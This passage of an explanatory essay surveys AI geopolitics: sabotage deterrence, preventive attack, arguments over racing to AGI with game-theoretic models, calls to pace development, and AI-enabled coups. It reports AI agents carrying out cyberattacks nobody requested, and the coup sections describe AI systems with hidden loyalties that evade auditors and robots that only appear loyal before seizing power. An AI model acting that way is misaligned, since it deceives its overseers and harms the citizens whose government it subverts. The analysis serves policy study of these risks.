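Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, it might choose less risky methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. These points reasonably support sabotage as a way to buy time, but they are weaker support for a stable standoff, because the leading state could rebuild and the attacks would have to continue.

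Heavier attacks would deter more, but the target could retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American dominance to some risk of nuclear war. Fearon's auction is a partial answer, since a government that feared for its survival might accept more risk than one defending a data centre. But it would have to be very sure of the threat, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either government would be. They suggest that the United States could reject MAIM by protecting and concealing its projects and threatening massive retaliation, though they call this risky.

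MAIM also depends heavily on whether Fearon is right. If AI cannot defeat a secure nuclear deterrent, states have much less reason to sabotage a rival that keeps control of its systems, though they would still have reason to stop one that might lose control.

### When a state might attack an AI project

Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran struck several Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A preventive attack would instead aim to limit a rival's future power.

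*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out conditions that make such an attack more or less likely. According to Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, the paper concludes that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Government advisers need to help leaders understand what AI might do, but convincing leaders that it will bring total dominance could give them a reason to attack. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Patell and Guest place *Superintelligence Strategy* among the works that rate preventive conflict most likely, and other work by Burdette among those that rate it least likely.

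As with the Soviet bomb in the 1940s, the temptation to attack depends on how large and how imminent the shift in power looks. It also depends on what an attack could achieve. If the follower is six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated China was in 2025, an attack that delayed the leader by six months would let it catch up. But a follower that close may not need to attack, particularly if it can steal the leader's model. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the Perry World House collection, suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans succeed first, then copy their work and put it to better use. The temptation would be strongest for a government that expected the lead to become permanent and had no way to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja give Russia as an example of a country with a weak AI industry that might prefer war in that position.

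Mueller adds that attacks are hard to deter when the attacker loses little by failing. A failed invasion brings enormous losses, but a failed attempt to hack a laboratory brings few, so a state may try to hack one even when it is unlikely to succeed.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore proposes making the AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. MAIM takes nearly the opposite approach, relying on data centres staying vulnerable. In the nuclear standoff, protecting missiles made war less likely because it removed the reward for striking first, while protecting cities threatened to make the other side's deterrent useless. Hardening a data centre is like protecting missiles unless the AI inside can defeat a nuclear deterrent, in which case it is like protecting cities.

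### How a leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use an AI lead to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". A promise is hard to believe because penalties for breaking it that look large today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The people who made the promise could also leave office, or change their minds once they had the power to break it.

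The United States could not show good faith simply by spending money, because an aggressive government would gladly spend the same amount. It would have even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty for breaking the promise restrains an aggressive government only if it is at least as large as the gain from trampling.

But rivals do not need complete reassurance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival would lose 100 if the United States trampled it and 20 if it started a preventive war. Attacking is then the better choice only if the rival thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 per cent. Suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such power, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and an 80 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall chance is 24 per cent, so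 the rival attacks. If reassurance lowers the last figure to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent and the rival holds back. The example shows why Patell and Guest think restraint could work when rivals are uncertain, but would be very hard to prove to a rival already convinced it would be trampled.

Patell and Guest think the United States could begin with several measures that need no technical breakthrough. Diplomats could hold regular talks about AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their *model specifications*, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, set strict rules for its own use of AI, and give Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and of decisions to use force. They think each measure is too weak on its own but several together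 might be enough.

A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an automated first strike, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

Stronger guarantees are much further off. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that cut the power to its own military data centres if it struck first. Patell and Guest regard all of these as speculative and far outside what any government would now accept. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret data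 centres and was not using its restrained AI to build an unrestrained successor.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think states can trust such assurances at all. They are probably right about a promise that nothing enforces. But a president who needs Congress's consent to attack is less free to do so, and the same check makes it harder for a few people to misuse the technology at home.

### What a nuclear-armed leader could gain

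Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and an AI lead would be most useful against those that also lack a nuclear-armed ally willing to fight for them. The leading state could find targets faster, disable communications and build weapons more cheaply. Azerbaijan's early use of drones similarly helped it take Nagorno-Karabakh. The leading state might also win limited territory that a nuclear power cared about but would not risk its cities for. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on American forces in the first stages of a war over Taiwan. Once both sides had similar AI, he thinks defenders would probably benefit more, because attackers have to cross open ground.

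A state leading in AI probably could not occupy Russia, China or the United States, or dictate to their governments on matters of survival. Enormous economic growth would not change this, since a much poorer country could still destroy the leading state's cities. This is least certain if the lead appears suddenly, before rivals can protect their weapons.

Fearon is more worried about individuals and small groups. He thinks that if AI let anyone design and release a deadly, highly infectious germ, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. He takes no position on whether AI systems acting for themselves are a serious threat.

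A nuclear deterrent also does not protect people from their own government. It can even leave them worse off, because a ruler who used AI to take complete control of a nuclear-armed country would have little reason to fear that foreign armies would remove him.

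## The proposal to race for artificial general intelligence

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Supporters of a race think the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. If they are right, the American government has a strong reason to make sure China does not build it first. James Fearon, however, doubts that even much better AI would let one country disarm another.

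The proposal went further than existing policy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, written a month later, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman noted that most of Washington still wanted a general technological lead over China. A country can have better chips and wider use of AI than its rivals without trying to build AGI first. But official language soon moved towards racing. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

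### Why supporters want to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only to that of nuclear weapons, and he expected whoever had it to dominate everyone else completely. He believed the free world's survival was at stake, partly because an authoritarian government could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

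Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make the technology safer. If two countries are nearly level, neither can easily stop to fix a fault. A country with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment. It could then use its strong position to get other countries to accept international safety rules.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to stay ahead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he argued that they should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and he hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Semafor's summary, his 19,000-word essay from January 2026 also discussed the technology's own dangers, including AI systems that seize power and individuals who build biological weapons. In his view, democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies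 but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. He supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would make this easier because a country can slow down without falling behind if its rival is slower too.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, opposes racing. According to the paper, the argument for racing works only if AGI is feasible soon, control of it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, it matters greatly which country gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or likely to start. The paper also reports two arguments for speed that do not depend on competition with China. One is that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures and economic growth. The other is that alignment researchers learn more from advanced systems, which can also do some of the research.

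### How bad a rival's victory would be

An invented example shows how much depends on what a government thinks would happen if its rival won. Give the government's own victory a value of 100, loss of control a value of 0, and the rival's victory a value of *v*. If the government holds back, there is a 10 per cent chance that humans lose control of the technology. If it races, the chance is 20 per cent. As long as humans keep control, the government has a 50 per cent chance of winning if it holds back and a 70 per cent chance if it races. The expected values are

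restraint = 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *v*) = 45 + 0.45*v*

racing = 0.8 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × *v*) = 56 + 0.24*v*

| Value of a rival's victory (*v*) | Restraint | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 56 |
| 30 | 58.5 | 63.2 |
| 60 | 72 | 70.4 |
| 90 | 85.5 | 77.6 |

The two policies are equally good when *v* is about 52. A government should race if it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as losing control, and hold back if it thinks that victory would be a little more than half as good as its own. Two advisers who agree on every probability can therefore recommend opposite policies because they value a rival's victory differently.

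People have disagreed about *v* before. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere. He thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. On the scale used here, he put even a Nazi victory well above zero. Someone who thought a Nazi victory would be worse than the end of humanity would make *v* negative, which would strengthen the case for racing even further.

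The threshold for *v* also depends on the probabilities. If racing raised the risk of losing control to 30 per cent instead of 20, restraint would be better for any *v* above about 17. If racing raised it only to 15 per cent, *v* would have to be above about 74.

The calculation so far assumes that the rival does not react. Suppose instead that it starts racing in reply, so that the government's chance of winning goes back to 50 per cent while the risk of losing control stays at 20. Racing then scores 40 + 0.4*v*, which is worse than the original restraint for every *v* from 0 to 100. But if the rival is going to race anyway, holding back might leave the same 20 per cent risk and only a 30 per cent chance of winning. Restraint then scores 24 + 0.56*v*, and racing is better for every *v* below 100. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether China is already racing, and whether an American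 programme would make it start.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that a race is under way. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not obviously talk or behave as if it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in competitive policies.

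In July 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave other signs that countries were not in a serious race. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. Many developers also published their models' weights, which a country in a serious race would be unlikely to allow.

On the other side, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. One company's plan does not show what the Chinese government intends, but the government could take over such a project if it changed its mind. Public behaviour is also limited evidence about secret programmes, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. A large AI project would be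 harder to hide because it needs so many chips and so much power, though its purpose might not be obvious.

On this evidence, the Chinese government probably was not in an all-out race for superintelligence, but nobody can be confident that it will stay out of one. Rendall and colleagues warn that it may feel compelled to join if Americans keep describing AI as a race. There is a precedent for racing an opponent who is far behind, since fear of a German bomb drove the original Manhattan Project and Germany never came close to building one.

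### Accepting the assumptions and rejecting the race

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be as powerful as Aschenbrenner expects, that it would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that a country would have to avoid three dangers to benefit from winning the race: war with a rival, loss of control, and the collapse of its own democracy. If it had an 80 per cent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 51 per cent.

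The race could lead to war because China might attack the American project before it succeeds, unless Chinese spies could steal enough of the work to keep up. Katzke and Futerman consider three other reasons China might not attack. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but the chips, power supplies and researchers would be hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, and the United States would then have no lead to use for safety work.

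Loss of control is also more likely in a world where the winner takes all. If AI improved gradually, other countries could copy each advance and keep up. A decisive lead therefore probably requires an extremely fast jump in ability, perhaps because AI systems are designing their successors. Control methods that worked on last month's system might fail on the new one, and researchers would have little time to replace them. Even if the winner kept control of its system, its leaders might use it against their own citizens.

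This argument works well against someone who is certain that superintelligence would be decisive. Someone who expects a large but ordinary advantage can reject much of it, though they also have less reason to want a crash programme. Showing that a race is dangerous is easier than getting out of one. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

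Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could simply lose the race. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would not attack first and that Washington would either intimidate China into accepting safety rules or overthrow its government with tolerable losses. It also assumes that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. The Trump administration has said that it wants global dominance in AI, but Rendall and colleagues think it has shown little concern for alignment.

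Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed itself makes safety research harder. If a race doubles the rate at which AI improves, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become less useful, because a developer under too much pressure to stop gains little from learning that its model is unsafe. Laws and institutions would have less time to adapt too. Better AI might speed up alignment research, but it cannot do much to speed up legislation or peace negotiations.

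### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Supporters of racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with such payoffs and change them in three steps. The table shows one country's payoff in each case.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
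|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After allowing for the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner goes hungry. Each country therefore needs to trust the other to hold back, and inspections could help.

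The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but treating them as real values shows how much a country would need to trust its rival. With the final payoffs, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. Katzke and Futerman use a similar table, in which mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and being left behind 0. With those values, the chance only has to be above one in nine.

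In the third row, a country gains nothing by holding back against a restrained rival and loses if the rival races, so it still has no positive reason to hold back. The argument for restraint therefore depends mostly on the final step, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could share safety research, check each other's compliance and punish cheating. Many supporters of racing doubt that countries could do this. The matrix makes clear what has to be true for restraint to make sense, but it does not show that the United States and China could agree on inspections.

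### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, several teams have different levels of capability, and each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1 once. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that nothing goes wrong.

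Each team values its own victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team values a rival's safe victory no more than a disaster. In the earlier example, a *v* of 60 corresponds to an enmity of 0.4.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by an amount *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it about that chance of a safe victory. If it stays behind, it expects *s* × (1 − *e*). Overtaking is better when *s* is greater than *d* / *e*, so the most safety the leader can afford is

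leader's safety = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.4, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. If enmity rises to 1, the risk is 70 per cent. With no lead, disaster is certain, because each team keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other.

The formula partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But if the leader's attempt to pull away makes the follower speed up, the lead may not grow, and the added enmity could increase the risk. Lower enmity reduces the risk whatever the size of the lead. The "windfall clause" in the title of the 2021 paper is a promise by developers to give away much of any enormous profits they make from AI, so that rivals would have less to lose by coming second.

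More teams generally make the race more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly behind can work out how much safety to give up to win.

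*Racing to the Precipice* assigns a value of 0 to both a disaster and a rival's victory at maximum enmity, so it cannot represent the disaster as worse. It also does not let the teams agree to stop. But allowing for a worse disaster does not always produce restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The government in the earlier example also raced when its rival was certain to, since holding back would not have lowered the 20 per cent risk of losing control.

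### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence for selfish reasons. In their model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race. There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and no chance if a pausing state wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs both states *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, and *W* = 1 means the winner takes everything.

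Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both follow the same policy. With the 15 per cent risk, a state pauses against a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

*B* measures how much racing improves a state's odds. It equals 0.15 divided by the level of technological uncertainty, so racing helps less when luck plays a larger part in who wins. For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

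| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable, as in a stag hunt. On the scale of the earlier example, a government would need to value a rival's victory at about 61 out of 100 before it would join a pause, and at about 90 before it would pause alone. So this model too depends heavily on how bad a government thinks a rival's victory would be.

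In an unequal race, by contrast, a responsible leader that pauses could tempt a less careful follower to race. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states follow the same policy, with the other values as in the first row. The leader does best to pause whenever *C* is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. But racing against a pausing leader raises the weaker state's chance of winning from 12 to about 38 per cent, so the weaker state races unless *C* is above about 3.6.

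Under this model's "moratorium", states still build superintelligence, but they do so carefully and without risk. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of building it first. The thresholds would change if careful development carried some risk, or if a pause meant giving up superintelligence. The states also move only once, so neither can observe the other's choice and respond.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and it is weak evidence of how the present American and Chinese governments would value a rival's victory. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence until it is safe.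 Leonard Dung co-wrote this paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three papers' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent papers would be.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By 2026 Amodei was asking for stronger limits on AI companies, including his own. In June he wrote that transparency laws were no longer enough and proposed binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with technical tests for the most advanced systems. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on developers to increase AI's capabilities more slowly.

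He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that, in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet.

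Amodei thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. But he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the need for advanced systems to study is now a weaker reason to hurry.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with help from governments where the law made coordination difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments under which each side could check the other's compliance.

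Amodei still believed that democracies must stay ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected stopping or pausing AI, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build it first. His plan is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety, and it works only while there is a lead, which is one reason he wants to keep advanced chips from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. Such controls may protect the American lead, but the Chinese government's hostile response suggests that they could make the third step harder.

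Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the general idea of pacing. Other critics thought government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected that slowing down would help China in the AI race, and praised President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins.

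Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. But his administration has not always acted as if it were in a race. It allowed Nvidia, an American chip designer, to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to hold China back would probably not do. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence also recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

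The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether rivals might slow down without being forced to. Their model has two profit-seeking firms, but they think it may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between the two. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at a rate *a* as its own AI improves and shrink at a rate *b* as its rival's improves. Two equal firms would both prefer to keep pace with safety research for ever, rather than race for ever, if

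effective disaster risk ≥ (1 − *g*) × (*a* − *b*)

The right side is the growth the firms give up by going slower. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, they give up 2 per cent a year, so pacing is worth it if racing brings an effective disaster risk of at least 2 per cent a year.

Even if all firms prefer pacing, they may still race, because each might gain by pulling ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and only pacing is stable at high risk. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, but even very fast safety research does not rule out a race.

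Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information makes a race more dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information helps them judge how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching and respond to a sprint, so information also deters cheating. Real developers can change course too, so the newer model is more realistic on this point, but only if they can see what their rivals are doing. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide that information within the United States. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but each government would choose what to disclose.

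## Using AI to seize and keep power inside a state

A state that won an AI race could still lose its democracy if its leaders used the technology against their own citizens. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about automated forces loyal to one person, but AI could also replace the officials who run the government and the workers who pay taxes to it. A small group might then be able to take over a country against the wishes of nearly everyone in it.

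### Why rulers need other people

Rulers need helpers, but those helpers are also a threat. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general who is good enough to win a war is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators tend to appoint mediocre loyalists, and their governments work badly as a result.

Rulers depend on ordinary workers too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served human interests only because they needed people to take part in the economy and government. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a tenth of workers strike, it loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If most of its revenue comes instead from AI companies' profits, and only 10 per cent from wages, the same strike costs it 1 per cent. Citizens could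 therefore lose influence without anyone staging a coup. Some oil-rich countries already have a similar problem, because their governments can fund themselves from oil and need little from taxpayers.

A military coup can succeed with little active support. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, summarises the argument of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence for agreement. A tenth of an army can win this way even if the rest would prefer the old government, because nobody can safely ask the others what they think. In established democracies the same process works against plotters,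 because soldiers expect one another to obey the law.

The new rulers then need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread.

A plot is easier to keep secret when fewer people are involved. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing it, a plot with 100 members has a 0.6 per cent chance of staying secret, and one with five has a 77 per cent chance. If Singh is right, people's choices stop being independent once a coup looks successful, because hardly anyone then wants to be the first to refuse. Human reluctance is therefore probably most useful as a check during the planning, the stage that AI might let a few people carry out alone.

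### Three ways AI could help

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what would happen if AI removed this check. It assumes AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots capable of replacing soldiers. In 2025, many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

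The simplest danger is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A president might replace officials with AI systems that put presidential orders first and barely check whether they are legal. Human officials can delay an order, refuse it or tell a journalist, but these systems would carry it out. The president would not need to hide this, and could argue that an elected leader is entitled to obedient staff.

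An AI system might also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to work for the institution using it while serving someone else, most likely the head of the company that made it. Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing. Hiding it would become easier if AI replaced the employees who might notice, or if a company's systems became far more capable than the tools its auditors used.

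A few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or designing weapons. A president or chief executive with sole access could use such a model to plan a political campaign, find loopholes in the constitution or break into military computers. Opponents could defend themselves if they had equally good AI.

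These dangers can reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to an excellent AI political adviser could ask it how to persuade the army to buy robots that obey the president.

### From military AI to a coup

One path that Forethought describes begins during a crisis with a rival country, when an army buys robots that can replace soldiers. The president, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. This can look like normal practice, because military AI systems have so far followed instructions and left human operators responsible for obeying the law. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but nobody decides which takes priority. Critics warn that the president could use the robots to stage a coup, but this seems speculative compared with the threat of war.

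Davidson told AXRP that the president would then probably use as little force as possible, to keep looking legitimate. The president might ignore the courts or the legislature. If people protested, the president might send robots to clear the streets, an order that human soldiers might have refused. Officials who objected would be replaced with AI systems. Each time nobody stopped the president, it would become clearer who was in charge.

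Seizing power would not require a fully automated army. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed if only 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He also thinks a robot army that simply obeys the president would violate the spirit of the American constitution, but he is not confident that it would violate the text.

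Such a coup could also cause humans to lose control of the country. If the robots only appeared loyal, the coup might succeed, and the AI might later remove the president. Humans would lose control this way because one person had concentrated power first.

### Countermeasures and their weak points

Forethought recommends training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. This is hard because in a constitutional crisis a president and a court may disagree about what the law is. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive legal case for an illegal order. And if military robots refuse too many legitimate orders, commanders will want to remove the restriction.

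Another proposal is that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Human officers could each control a small group of robots, or any large operation could require approval from several officials. Suppose each official has a 10 per cent chance of approving an illegal order and a 95 per cent chance of approving a lawful and urgent one. If three officials must agree, the chance that the illegal order goes through falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The chance for the lawful order also falls, from 95 per cent to 86 per cent, which commanders would dislike in a war. The protection also depends on the officials deciding independently, so requiring three approvals adds very little if the president chooses three loyal friends.

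Forethought also wants armies to buy AI from several independent developers, so that no one developer could subvert the whole force. Davidson's point about the 10 per cent shows a weakness in this plan. Ten developers with equal shares would give little protection if nine of their systems did nothing while the tenth seized the capital. The other nine would have to resist, but robots fighting each other over a disputed reading of the constitution would also be dangerous.

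*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control could fail, adds that dividing forces helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. For example, if three forces used robots from three different makers but ran them all from one company's data centres, anyone who controlled the data centres could stop all three.

Independent auditors could check models for hidden loyalties, and companies could split each model's development between teams so that no executive could change it alone. Auditors would need extensive access to the models and their training data, which companies may refuse. Like 80,000 Hours, Forethought would share the most dangerous abilities only with several trusted bodies. Compared with giving only one person access, this would make misuse by terrorists a little more likely but a coup much less likely.

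A leader who wanted to seize power would try to remove these protections first. Forethought replies that a government cannot change its contracts with AI companies on its own. That looks less reassuring now that the Pentagon has refused limits Anthropic wanted on military use of its models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The stronger argument is that many people would seize power only if they had an easy chance. Modest obstacles could stop them, particularly if lawmakers create those obstacles before the army has robots that a leader could use to defy them.

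### Whether a company could overpower nations

Private companies have occasionally helped to overthrow governments, usually in poor countries, as when a fruit company arranged a coup in a "banana republic". Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to take over its home country. A manufacturer that tried this would need soldiers to use the weapons and would have to conspire with other manufacturers. An AI company might not need soldiers or other companies if its systems both designed and controlled the weapons and it had no close competitor.

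*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains how a company might use AI to seize power inside a state. Governments will need AI to protect people from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's AI became much better than everyone else's, only that company's own product might be good enough to defend against it. A government that bought this product would depend on the company, whose AI might obey the chief executive instead of the government. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army.

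In June 2026 the leading AI companies were only a few months apart. Cotra thinks such a gap could become far more important if AI greatly speeds up AI research. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old speed. But a competitor could reach the same point three months later unless the leader found a way to stop it. The leader would therefore have to use its better software to take control of a country quickly, and building enough weapons might take longer than designing them.

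One way to prevent this would be to keep several companies level with one another. Cotra points out that this would be hard to arrange and that a close race leaves companies less time to make their systems safe. She is more interested in two rules. The first would require companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants to buy it. The second would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Someone outside the company would have to check that it follows both rules.

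The first rule would do a lot to prevent exclusive access, but it would also force a company either to sell a model that was very good at hacking or designing pathogens or to stop using it internally. Forethought's plan to share dangerous abilities with a few trusted bodies seems a better compromise. The second rule has the same problem as Forethought's proposal for law-abiding AI, since people may disagree about what the law requires.

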